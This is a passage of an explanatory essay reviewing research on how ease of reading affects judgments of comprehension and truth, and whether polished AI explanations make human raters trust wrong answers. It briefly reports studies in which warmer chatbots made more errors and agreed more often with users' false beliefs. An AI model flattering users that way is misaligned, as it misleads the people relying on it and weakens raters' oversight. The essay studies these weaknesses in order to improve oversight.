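Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky (2002) examined whether readers use ease of processing to predict how well they will do on a test of a text. Readers predicted higher scores for texts that were easier to process, even when the extra ease did not improve their performance, as in the fourth experiment.

Readers can even do worse on text that is easier to read. In 1990 Ruth Maki and colleagues had people read paragraphs, some with letters missing. People scored higher on the paragraphs with missing letters and judged their comprehension of them more accurately, presumably because filling in the letters made them pay more attention. Similarly, the fifth graders in the study by Katzir and colleagues understood more when the type was smaller.

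Perceived effort shows the same pattern. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people who felt they were working harder were less confident that they had learned, but their perceived effort was only indirectly related to what they had learned. *The Accuracy of Metacomprehension Judgments* (2012) describes the related optimum-effort hypothesis, that people are worst at telling which texts they have understood when reading feels easy and takes very little effort.

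Ease isn't a worthless cue. A chemist finds a chemistry paper easier than a novice does, and really does understand it better. In general, cues that come from the experience of reading are better guides than cues available beforehand, such as interest in the topic. The trouble is that readers can't easily tell whether a text felt easy because they knew the subject or because somebody wrote it well. When language models write every explanation in the same smooth prose, the second source of ease is always present, and it reveals nothing about which explanations the reader has understood. (People also take ease as a sign that a statement is true, which is a separate error.)

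### What makes readers better judges

Since readers go by the wrong cues, researchers have tried to give them better ones. One method is to have people write a few keywords or a short summary for each text before they judge their comprehension. People who write immediately after reading can still draw on the wording. But if they read all the texts before writing, the wording fades and they have to rely on the situation model, so how hard they find the task is a clue to how well they understood. In one experiment by Keith Thiede and colleagues (2003), delayed keywords raised the average gamma among adults from 0.27 to 0.70, which means the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 64% to 85%. Sixth graders in another study reached about 0.40.

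Both parts of the method seem necessary. Waiting before making the judgement didn't help on its own, and neither did thinking about the text or reading a ready-made list of keywords.

The 0.70 is well above what most studies have found. Averaged over 26 comparisons between students who used some method of this sort and students who just read, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.41. That is an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations, or 0.41 after a correction for small studies that may have gone unpublished. (The starting point of 0.14 is lower than the 0.24 that Prinz and colleagues found, perhaps because all of these studies tested inference.) Results varied a good deal from study to study:

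- Telling students to expect questions that require inference, with samples, had a large effect.
- Delayed summaries had a medium effect.
- Delayed keywords and reading the text twice had small to medium effects.
- Self-explanation, in which students explain the text to themselves as they read, had no reliable effect on average. There were only two studies, and they pointed in opposite directions.

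The differences between methods were not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, so the order is tentative.

Telling students to expect inference questions is encouraging as a method because it has a large effect and takes little effort. Griffin and colleagues found that it worked without sample questions, even when students learned what the test would be like only after they had finished reading. Since it was too late to read differently, the students must have changed the evidence they used to judge their understanding. They therefore already had better evidence and had not been using it. In the fourth experiment, the instruction further improved the accuracy of these judgments among students who were already explaining the text to themselves.

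These methods improved comprehension itself much less, by 0.13 standard deviations on average. Delayed summaries and keywords didn't reliably improve it. The methods help people notice that they haven't understood, but the misunderstanding remains. A student then has to study the text again, but noticing may be enough for a rater, who can decline to give a verdict.

Just asking people how well they understood doesn't work. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) had people judge their learning after each section of a textbook, and found that this mostly didn't improve comprehension. People apparently don't test themselves in order to answer. Their judgements become considerably more accurate when they take a practice test first, according to the meta-analysis of 115 studies.

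### Having to explain

Many people have felt sure they understood something until they tried to explain it to somebody else. In *Self-regulated learning*, Hoffmann (2021) opens an interview with Anja Prinz on this experience. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) produced it in the laboratory and called it the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants rated how well they understood how everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks work. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again, and their ratings fell. The ratings stayed low after participants tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

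General overconfidence would not explain the pattern. When Rozenblit and Keil repeated the experiment with capital cities, film plots and procedures such as baking biscuits, ratings fell much less or not at all. People can tell in a second whether they know the capital of Brazil by trying to recall it, but they rarely test themselves by explaining how a lock works. Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that being able to see or picture a device's parts makes people think they know how the parts work together.

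These people were judging what they already knew, not a text they had just read, so the experiments don't show how far a reader's confidence in an AI explanation would fall. But the illusion is strongest for knowledge of how one step leads to another, which is what a rationale is supposed to convey. A reader of a rationale can also see all the parts, because each step is written out in a readable sentence, and could easily mistake seeing the steps for knowing why each one follows.

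The fall in confidence shows that people rate their understanding lower when they have to use it, which is partly good news. But it doesn't show that they get better at telling which explanations they have understood, and the mixed results for self-explanation are a reason to doubt that they do.

### Asking a rater whether it was clear

Suppose a rater reads the polished but wrong rationale about the tank, and the only question on the rating form is "Was this explanation clear?" The rater reasonably says yes, because the explanation is clear. From this answer, the developer learns about the wording and how easy the rater found it, but very little about whether the rater pictured 20% of 80 litres.

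Changing the question to "Did you understand this explanation?" would help only a little. A correlation of 0.24 means people's judgements account for about 6% of the variation in their test scores (0.24 squared). The rater would also tend to answer based on how easy the explanation was to read and how much of it they remember, as students do when nobody has told them what understanding involves.

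Asking raters about clarity may even make matters worse. Telling students to expect inference questions gets them to consult their situation models. By the same logic, telling raters that clarity counts should direct them to how the text reads. The experiments with students don't establish this, and their conditions differ in ways that could matter. Raters can usually look back at the explanation to check a step while they judge it, whereas students in most of these experiments knew they would take the test without the text. But the students who were looking for contradictions in 1982 could also look back, and with the longer texts and the "new" wording, half of them missed the contradiction and reported that they had understood.

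To find out whether raters understood an explanation, a developer therefore needs them to use it, for example by applying its reasoning to the earlier case of a tank that loses half its water. A rater who replies "it ends up full" has followed the reasoning correctly, and may then notice that something is wrong with it.

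## Why does easy reading make a statement seem true?

Someone who finds the polished rationale about the tank easy to read may take that ease as a sign that they understand the rationale and that it is true. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1970s, mostly by showing students single sentences of trivia. The effects are real but fairly small, and relying on ease isn't always a mistake.

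### From ease to belief

The standard explanation is that readers feel how easy a text is to take in but don't notice what makes it easy, such as clear type, familiar wording or a tidy structure. When they then have to decide whether the text is true, and have little else to go on, the feeling of ease makes them more likely to judge it true.

In the tank rationale, "the two changes cancel" takes no effort to read. It sounds right to a reader who hasn't worked out 20% of 80, but the wording makes it easy to read whether or not the arithmetic is correct.

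People use feelings of ease and difficulty in judgements of trust, risk and beauty as well as truth (Schwarz, 2020). These feelings can even outweigh the content of people's thoughts. In experiments that Schwarz cites in a paper on consumers, the more of a product's good points people had brought to mind, the less they liked it. Presumably the later points were hard to come up with, and people took the difficulty as a sign that the product wasn't very good.

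People can discount a feeling if they know where it came from. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, give the example of guessing which of two cities is larger. People usually pick the one they have heard of, and are often right. But they don't assume Chernobyl is large just because they recognize the name, since they know why they have heard of it.

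The source of ease is seldom obvious, and people seem unable to tell one source from another. In a 2007 experiment by Christian Unkelbach, one group saw a set of statements in which every easy-to-read one was true ("A day has 24 h.") and every hard-to-read one was false ("Aluminum is heavier than gold."). Another group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged a second set of statements whose truth they didn't know. The first group tended to believe the easy ones, and the other group tended to believe the hard ones. The reversal appeared even when Unkelbach varied ease through colour contrast in the first set and through repetition in the second, so participants had apparently learned something about ease in general. Unkelbach concluded that people normally link ease with truth because experience has taught them to.

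### Colours and rhymes

The cleanest experiments change how easy a statement is to read but keep its wording the same. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

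Rhyme has a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 rhyming sayings that students in a pilot test had never come across, such as "Woes unite foes". They also wrote two non-rhyming versions of each ("Misfortunes unite foes", "Woes unite enemies"). Sixty other students rated one version of each saying from 1 to 9 for how accurately it described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two non-rhyming versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. When the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate, all 60 students said no.

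The students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and the versions did not differ significantly (7.06 for the rhymes, 6.83 and 7.11 for the rest). This does not fit well with the standard explanation, which assumes that the rhymes felt easier. Perhaps rhymes please people without being easier to understand, as the researchers proposed at the time, when they named the effect after Keats's line "beauty is truth". A year later, in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they attributed it to ease of processing instead. Either way, asking these students whether a saying was easy to understand would not have exposed the bias.

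In the experiments from 2000, the advantage of rhyme also shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. A similar caution might help people who rate AI explanations, though good organisation is harder to ignore than rhyme because readers need it to follow the argument.

Ease has a stronger effect when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which ease made statements seem truer most strongly when they followed a run of moderately difficult ones. If the same holds for prose, a polished explanation should be most persuasive among rough ones. A rater who reads only polished explanations may come to expect the polish and give it less weight.

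### Repetition

Most of the research on ease and truth concerns repetition. In the original experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues (1977), people heard 40 statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a later session they heard 20 of them again, mixed with 20 new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

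In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report suspiciously large effects. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

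For comparison, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the studies used different materials, but people clearly respond to more than familiarity when they have other information to judge by.

Repetition seems to make people readier to say "true" (in signal detection terms, a lower c) without making them better at telling true from false (d′ stays about the same). Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between its effect on true statements (0.46) and on false ones (0.33). *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) reports a similar pattern from response times. People read repeated items faster and leaned towards "true" when answering, and there was some sign that they also gathered support for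 "true" more quickly while still reading.

Restating the gist of a claim in other words also makes it seem truer. In the meta-analysis, this had at least as large an effect as repeating the identical wording (0.63 against 0.36), although the difference was not statistically significant and the 0.63 estimate rests on only 16 results. Explanations often state a conclusion, argue for it and then state it again, so they may gain a little credibility from repetition alone.

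Paying people to be accurate does not remove the effect, and neither does relevant knowledge. General warnings that some statements may be false made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis. Two things did:

- When people judged whether each statement was true the first time they saw it, the later effect of repetition fell to 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. When they had only read the statements, it was 0.47. Other experiments suggest that this protection wears off after about two days.
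- When people received some sign that particular statements were false, they later rated those statements as slightly less true than new ones. Feedback and information about unreliable sources worked much better than labels, though some of these comparisons rest on very few results.

People who rate AI answers already judge whether a claim is true when they first read it, which should protect them from believing it more because it is repeated. This may not protect them from believing a claim more because it is well written, since polished writing affects the first reading itself.

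A rival account of why repetition works is that meeting a statement again strengthens the links in memory between its ideas, and people judge it true because the ideas fit together well. Ye and colleagues regard this as compatible with the account based on ease. But if stronger links explain most of the effect, studies of repetition are weaker evidence about polished writing, which makes a sentence easier to read the first time. The experiments on colour are then the closer comparison, and their effects are smaller.

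### Long words and easy science

Trivia and proverbs are very different from an explanation of several paragraphs. Some experiments use longer texts, but most don't measure whether people believe a particular statement.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, varied the complexity of the vocabulary in pieces of writing and asked people how intelligent the author was. The more complex the vocabulary, the less intelligent people thought the author. According to Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less intelligent*, he prepared one text, the summary of a sociology dissertation, by replacing every word of nine or more letters with the second-shortest alternative in Microsoft Word's thesaurus.

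The text was simplified in an unusually mechanical way, so the simpler version is unlikely to have contained better ideas. But readers can think an author is intelligent without believing what the author says. The results also show that polish is different from grand vocabulary. A model that uses many long words could still make a poor impression, and short, plain sentences may be the most persuasive kind of polish.

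In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had people without specialist training read science articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgments and felt less need to consult an expert. Articles for the public also leave out technical detail and qualifications, so ease of reading may not be the only cause. But the group's earlier experiments comparing easier and harder texts had similar results.

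For oversight, this extra confidence may matter more than the extra agreement. A reader who finds an explanation of a drug interaction hard to follow knows to ask a pharmacist. If a simpler explanation makes the reader feel able to judge it alone, nobody qualified will check the answer.

### Would harder text make people think?

If easy text makes people too trusting, harder text might make them more careful. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported evidence for this. They gave 40 students three short problems with tempting wrong answers, like the tank problem. Among students who read the problems in clear type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small grey italics. The researchers argued that students took the difficulty of reading as a sign not to trust their first thought.

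However, Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found that hard-to-read type made no difference to how many problems people solved. It slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason.

In some studies, people understood a passage better when it was harder to read, as when smaller type helped fifth graders. The students in Alter's study had a different task, which was to resist a wrong answer. Nobody has shown that making an explanation harder to read reliably helps readers find mistakes in it.

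Making AI answers harder to read could also lead raters to reject correct ones. In Reber and Schwarz's experiment, people were less likely to call a statement true when it was hard to read, but nothing in the result suggests that they got better at spotting false statements. Raters who read AI answers in pale yellow type might accept fewer wrong answers only because they accepted fewer answers overall.

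### When ease is a reasonable clue

Relying on ease makes sense if true statements are usually easier to read than false ones. Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should then infer from a smooth statement:

P(true | smooth) = P(smooth | true) × P(true) / [P(smooth | true) × P(true) + P(smooth | false) × P(false)]

Suppose 80% of the statements someone reads are true, and that 90% of the true ones but only 30% of the false ones read smoothly. Of 1,000 statements, 720 would be true and smooth, and 60 would be false and smooth. A smooth statement would therefore have a 720 in 780 chance of being true, or about 92%, compared with 80% for all statements.

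Now suppose that a language model writes the statements, and that 90% of the false ones read smoothly too. There are still 720 smooth statements that are true, but now 180 that are false, so the chance that a smooth statement is true falls to 80%. The reader would have assumed the same chance without looking at the wording.

| | Smooth statements that are true | Rough statements that are true |
|---|---|---|
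| **30% of false statements are smooth** | 92% | 36% |
| **90% of false statements are smooth** | 80% | 80% |

A reader who keeps the old habit is about 12 points too sure of statements that are easy to read and 44 points too suspicious of those that are hard to read. That reader may reject a correct answer because it is badly written.

The overconfidence grows when more of the answers are wrong. If only half are true, as in the test that Palod and colleagues designed, readers who follow the old habit will think a smooth answer has a 75% chance of being true, when the chance is really 50%. Readers most need to be careful on hard questions.

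These percentages are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. Reber and Unkelbach make a more modest argument that people are justified in using ease as a clue to truth. They consider only statements that people have met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy. The chance that an easy statement is true is then the share of true statements among those people have met. If that share is above half, they argue, people who lean towards believing easy statements will be right more often than not.

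They illustrate this with an experiment in which students judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of the statements had been true, the students would have been right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). That is better than guessing, but someone who called every statement true would have been right 90% of the time. The argument shows that leaning towards belief is reasonable when most statements are true, but not that ease helps anyone pick out the true ones.

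Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to think that easy reading might be a sign of truth. A fact has one correct version and many possible false ones, so people should hear the true height of the Great Pyramid more often than any particular wrong figure. True statements also have to be consistent with each other, and people find related ideas easier to process than unrelated ones. And most speakers try to say what they believe. The researchers acknowledge exceptions, such as advertising and political campaigns, where someone may repeat a falsehood because repetition is persuasive.

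These reasons apply less well to an AI explanation. The reader has usually never seen it before, so repetition by other people does little to make it easy to read. A wrong explanation can also be consistent on the surface, as the polished rationale about the tank shows.

In human writing, good prose may have been a further clue to truth, because someone who took care to write well may also have taken care to check the facts. A language model can produce good prose without that care. If people learned from human writing to trust text that reads easily, they could in principle learn not to, as Unkelbach's participants did. But those participants got clear feedback, and ease perfectly predicted whether a statement was true. Raters often never find out which answers were wrong, and learning that a clue means nothing may be harder than learning that it means the opposite.

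### Clear explanations of wrong answers

Researchers don't need human readers to study whether more polished AI output is still more likely to be correct. Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, analysed a 2025 challenge in which AI systems answered questions about images from inside the digestive tract and explained their answers. Another AI model scored each explanation from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including clarity, correctness and faithfulness.

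On the hardest type of question, which asked whether a medical finding was present, the scoring model gave the explanations an average of 0.66 for clarity but only 0.10 for correctness and 0.06 for faithfulness. By those scores, the systems wrote fairly clear explanations of answers that were nearly always wrong.

There are reasons for some caution about that opinion. Clinicians did not check the scores at scale. In a separate part of the challenge, where systems had to give answers but not explain them, questions about whether a finding was present were among the easiest, with an average score of 0.93. The very low score for explanations may therefore be partly due to how the organisers set or scored the task. The faithfulness score is also hard to interpret, because a model that reads only the text of an explanation cannot check what led another system to its answer.

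Comparisons between teams don't depend on one type of question. Gautam and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst teams was 0.28 for clarity and 0.47 for faithfulness. The winning team had both the clearest explanations (0.90) and the most correct ones (0.86), so clarity was of some use as a guide. But the fourth-placed team scored 0.82 for clarity and 0.59 for correctness, while the third-placed team scored 0.63 and 0.74. Someone choosing between those two by clarity would have picked the team that was wrong more often.

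Most of the systems were small models that the teams had adapted for the task, and the challenge included no leading commercial model. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of their fluent answers is true. They also write well more consistently, so their wrong answers contain fewer clumsy sentences that could alert a reader.

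## Does polished wording raise trust in wrong AI answers?

Testing whether polish makes people believe a wrong answer requires changing the wording while keeping the answer the same, as in the two versions of the wrong rationale about the tank. Few experiments with AI text do this. Many more change something that often accompanies good writing, such as length or a confident tone, and their results are easy to mistake for effects of polish.

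### Polish and its companions

A writer could change the sentence "The two changes cancel" in several ways without making it any better written.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Length | The two changes cancel, since the tank gets back afterwards whatever it lost at first, which leaves nothing missing. |
| Confidence | I am certain that the two changes cancel. |
| Warmth | Good question, lots of people wonder about this! The two changes cancel. |
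| Citation | The two changes cancel, according to a physics website. |
| Layout | **Answer:** The two changes cancel. |

Some of these changes give the reader information that can justify believing an answer more. The reader can check a source, a longer answer may contain an extra reason, and "I am certain" is a claim, honest or not, about how reliable the answer is. Polished wording gives the reader no such information unless well-written answers are right more often.

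An experiment on polish should therefore keep all five the same. The tank rationales nearly meet this standard. The halting version of the wrong rationale is five words longer than the polished version, so if people believed the polished version more, extra length couldn't be the reason.

### Awkward but right, smooth but wrong

Translation software had this problem before chatbots did. Older systems often produced broken sentences when they got the meaning wrong, so awkward wording was a useful warning. The neural systems that came into wide use around 2016 produced much smoother sentences, including some that meant something different from the original.

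In a 2018 pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat showed people output from a translation system and surveyed their trust in it. Some translations were good, some gave the right meaning in awkward wording, and some read well but gave the wrong meaning. People reacted strongly against the awkward translations and were much less concerned about the wrong ones.

The study separates polish from accuracy because its awkward translations had the right meaning and its wrong translations read smoothly. But awkwardness and error can't be measured on a common scale, so whether fluency "matters more" than accuracy depends partly on which examples the researchers choose. A badly garbled sentence may well reduce trust more than a slightly wrong one, while a slightly clumsy sentence may well reduce it less than one with an absurd meaning.

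In a 2026 study, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared eloquent and curt chatbots that gave either correct or incorrect information. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) All participants had passed a quiz on the subject. They rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

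This is a narrower finding than it may sound, because the two chatbots that people rated alike differ in both fluency and accuracy. Suppose people gave these invented ratings out of 7:

| | Curt | Eloquent |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 3 | 4 |
| **Correct** | 4 | 5 |

The two 4s match the university's finding. Yet people in this example still rated correct answers above wrong ones whenever the style was the same. The match does imply that making a curt, wrong chatbot eloquent would raise its rating as much as correcting its facts. (The two would also match if neither fluency nor accuracy made any difference, but the university attributes the match to fluent language.)

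That would already be a problem for someone overseeing an AI system, because the ratings would not help a developer choose between those two chatbots. Raters who saw the two answers side by side might do better, since they could notice that the answers contradicted each other and check.

The quiz makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the result, though someone could pass it without knowing the particular fact a chatbot gets wrong. A bigger worry is that a "curt" answer is usually short and a little cold, so some of the effect may be due to length or warmth.

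### What two similar scores can show

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to read three short summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rate each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and the researchers invented the others to match them in length, tone and scholarly style. One false summary credited silk to an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which never existed. When the summaries carried no label, people rated the false ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43).

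The researchers call this the "fluency trap", meaning that readers take good writing as a sign of truth. Some participants' comments fit that explanation, including one that the summaries sounded "believable and well written". But all the summaries were polished, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better with rougher ones. The researchers also excluded anyone who claimed expertise in the subjects, and a layperson has little chance of knowing that a plausible-sounding dynasty is invented. If a layperson rates everything at about 6 out of 10, that isn't clear evidence of over-trust.

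A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that people had no ability to tell true from false. A difference of 0.5 with a p-value of .43 implies a standard error of about 0.63, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the false summaries to 0.7 points in favour of the true ones. People were evidently not good at this task, but they could have had a slight ability that the experiment was too small to detect. A 0.7-point advantage for the true summaries would be about 0.3 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of easy-to-read colours on belief in trivia.

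A more serious problem is that the true and false summaries were about different subjects:

| | True summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **No label** | 5.78 (quantum computing) | 6.28 (silk, matcha) |
| **"Made with AI" label** | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | 5.04 (quantum computing) |
| **Display of evidence** | 8.08 (quantum computing, silk) | 3.93 (matcha) |

Suppose people found any text on quantum computing about 1.1 points less believable than the others, found true texts about 0.6 points more believable than false ones, and the label lowered every rating by about 0.2 points. These assumptions come within a tenth of a point of all four averages in the first two rows. People would then have had some ability to tell true from false even without the label, and the label would not have improved it. This many assumptions can always be made to fit four averages, so this is only a possibility,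 but the experiment can't rule it out.

The gap for the display of evidence, however, is more than four points, which is too large for the choice of subjects to explain easily.

### Longer and surer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length and confidence separately. They showed people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In the main experiment on style, 179 people read answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. The questions and answers stayed the same across styles.

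People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the AUC, the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation at all, and the data favoured "no difference" by about four to one. If people's impressions follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, then

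d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

which makes d′ about 0.14 with long explanations and 0.25 with none. Both are very low. Longer explanations seem to have made people readier to accept answers in general, which is a change in acceptance bias.

Confident wording had a strong effect too. People rated answers as more likely to be correct when the wording was "somewhat sure" than when it was "not sure", and more likely still when it was "sure". However, the explanations differed in their reasoning as well as their tone. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the right answer is that both then have the same velocity. The short, confident explanation relied on the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions (momentum is). The long, unsure one included a concern that the carts might move in different directions, even though they are stuck together. A reader who trusted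 the unsure version less may have been reacting to its odd argument as well as to its tone.

Confident wording also differs from polish in that a developer can make it informative. The probability that a model assigned to its own answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person which one is right, though, and people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

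Other evidence on confident wording is mixed. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes a study of 24 people who found confident answers more credible, but some lost trust in a chatbot that seemed too sure of itself, especially if it couldn't support what it wrote. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) tested 606 people and found that neither expressions of uncertainty nor human-like wording changed their trust. The results may disagree partly because participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues saw a mixture of styles over 40 questions, which would have made the differences stand out. Ease of reading also affects belief more when it is unexpected.

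### Chatty and warm

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people judged a chatbot's false health information more credible when its style was more conversational. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants believed they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each sent the chatbot one question from a prepared set and got false information back, in either a more or a less conversational style. The more conversational style made even absurd claims more credible, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

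Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people often assume machines lack human intuition and judgement, and a chatbot that converses well weakens that assumption, which makes people less wary of it. If they are right, the effect comes from the chatbot seeming more like a person, so a well-written encyclopedia article would not produce it.

Because the experiment used only false information, it can't show whether conversational style made people worse at telling correct information from false. The style might have made them believe correct information more as well.

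The effect of warm wording is also hard to isolate, because training a model to be warm changes what it tells people. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (2026) reports that warmer models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice, and were around 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. A developer who compares a warm model with a neutral one is therefore comparing answers that differ in content as well as wording, unless someone has checked that the content is the same.

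### Citations and layout

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. Some of those who saw citations got web addresses drawn at random from other participants' questions. The chatbot wrote its answers the same way for everyone, so the wording did not depend on the citations.

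Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers found the relevant citations by running a web search on the answer after the chatbot had written it, so even these did not show where the answer had come from.

People hovered over a citation to see its address for only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. When they checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). Citations therefore raised trust only when people did not check them. Ding and colleagues did not vary whether the answers were true, so their experiment measured trust in general, not trust in wrong answers.

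Limited evidence suggests that layout matters less. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed people text by humans and by language models in several user interfaces. People found the texts about equally credible in each interface. They also found the AI text clearer and more engaging than the human text, but no more trustworthy. This is some evidence against a large effect of polish, though the AI and human texts differed in more than clarity.

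### What is left for polish

The effects of length, stated confidence, conversational style and citations are separate from the effect of polished wording. Experiments that add or remove a whole explanation don't isolate the effect of wording, because they also change what the reader knows.

The remaining evidence comes from the translation survey, the Radboud chatbot study, and the experiments on trivia and proverbs. Their results all agree in direction, so polish probably has some effect on belief in wrong AI answers. But the translation survey was a pilot, the Radboud study may have mixed polish with length or warmth, and the sentences in the trivia experiments were far shorter than a typical AI explanation. The size of the effect on someone reading several paragraphs is unknown. It may well be smaller than the effect of the random citations and unfounded claims of certainty that can accompany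 polished wording. That would be useful to know, since developers can remove those features without making the answer harder to read.

### When readers catch the mistake

Eloquence apparently made up for errors in the Radboud study even though the participants knew something about the subject, which should make readers less reliant on wording. Knowledge also doesn't remove the effect of repetition on belief. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, most participants knew too little to correct the AI. They chose its answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those same questions. None of these studies compared experts and novices on the same polished and unpolished texts, which would directly test whether knowledge reduces the effect of wording.

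People notice large errors more readily than small ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate the accuracy of answers that were correct, slightly wrong or badly wrong. Correct answers got the highest ratings and badly wrong ones the lowest, so people do respond to the content of AI text. But one false step in an otherwise correct explanation, like the one in the tank rationale, is harder to catch than a claim that the tank is on fire. Style still matters when errors are large, since the conversational chatbot gained credibility even for the claim about ginger.

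Nahar and colleagues also warned some participants that the answers might contain hallucinations. The warning lowered people's ratings of wrong answers without significantly lowering their ratings of correct ones, so people distinguished the two better. Most warnings achieve less. General warnings made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition, and in Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon warning of possible errors didn't reduce trust. Perhaps a warning helps when it makes people recheck the content and they know enough to judge it.

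Tools that let people check information work better, provided people use them. Besides the icon, Liao and Sundar tested an optional button for checking the information and one that people had to click before going on. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Some of those who chose to click may already have been suspicious, but people had to click the compulsory button whether they were suspicious or not.

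Nearly half of Liao and Sundar's participants who had the choice checked the information, whereas participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked 10% of the cited answers. The difference probably has a lot to do with effort and repetition. Liao and Sundar's participants had one answer and a button for checking it, while Ding's had ten answers with small numerals for citations. Someone who rates hundreds of answers a week is more like Ding's participants.

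People can also over-trust a checking tool. In the third condition of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a panel beside the text showed how many of its claims had support, for instance "5/5". People followed the panel closely, so true summaries averaged 8.08 and false ones 3.93. But the researchers had set the panel by hand to be always right. They also built an automatic version, which searches the web for each claim and checks whether the model contradicts itself when it answers the same question five times. On 200 AI answers, 41 of them wrong, its AUC was 0.535, hardly better than guessing. Counting supporting sources alone did no better than chance (0.47), because the web contains plenty of support for popular misconceptions. The check for contradictions did best, at 0.60.

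People who rely on such a panel would trust an answer with a false "5/5" more than the text alone. Like a random citation, the false score would raise their trust without good reason, but it would be more persuasive.

### When easier wording helps

None of this is a reason to make AI explanations clumsy, because clumsy wording could lead readers to reject correct ones.

The best evidence that easier wording helps comes from a large randomised study by Theo Guidroz and colleagues at Google, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They used a language model to simplify the wording of 31 difficult texts on subjects such as law, finance, computer science and biomedical research, while keeping as much of the content as possible. They then gave 4,563 people either original or simplified texts and tested them with multiple-choice questions.

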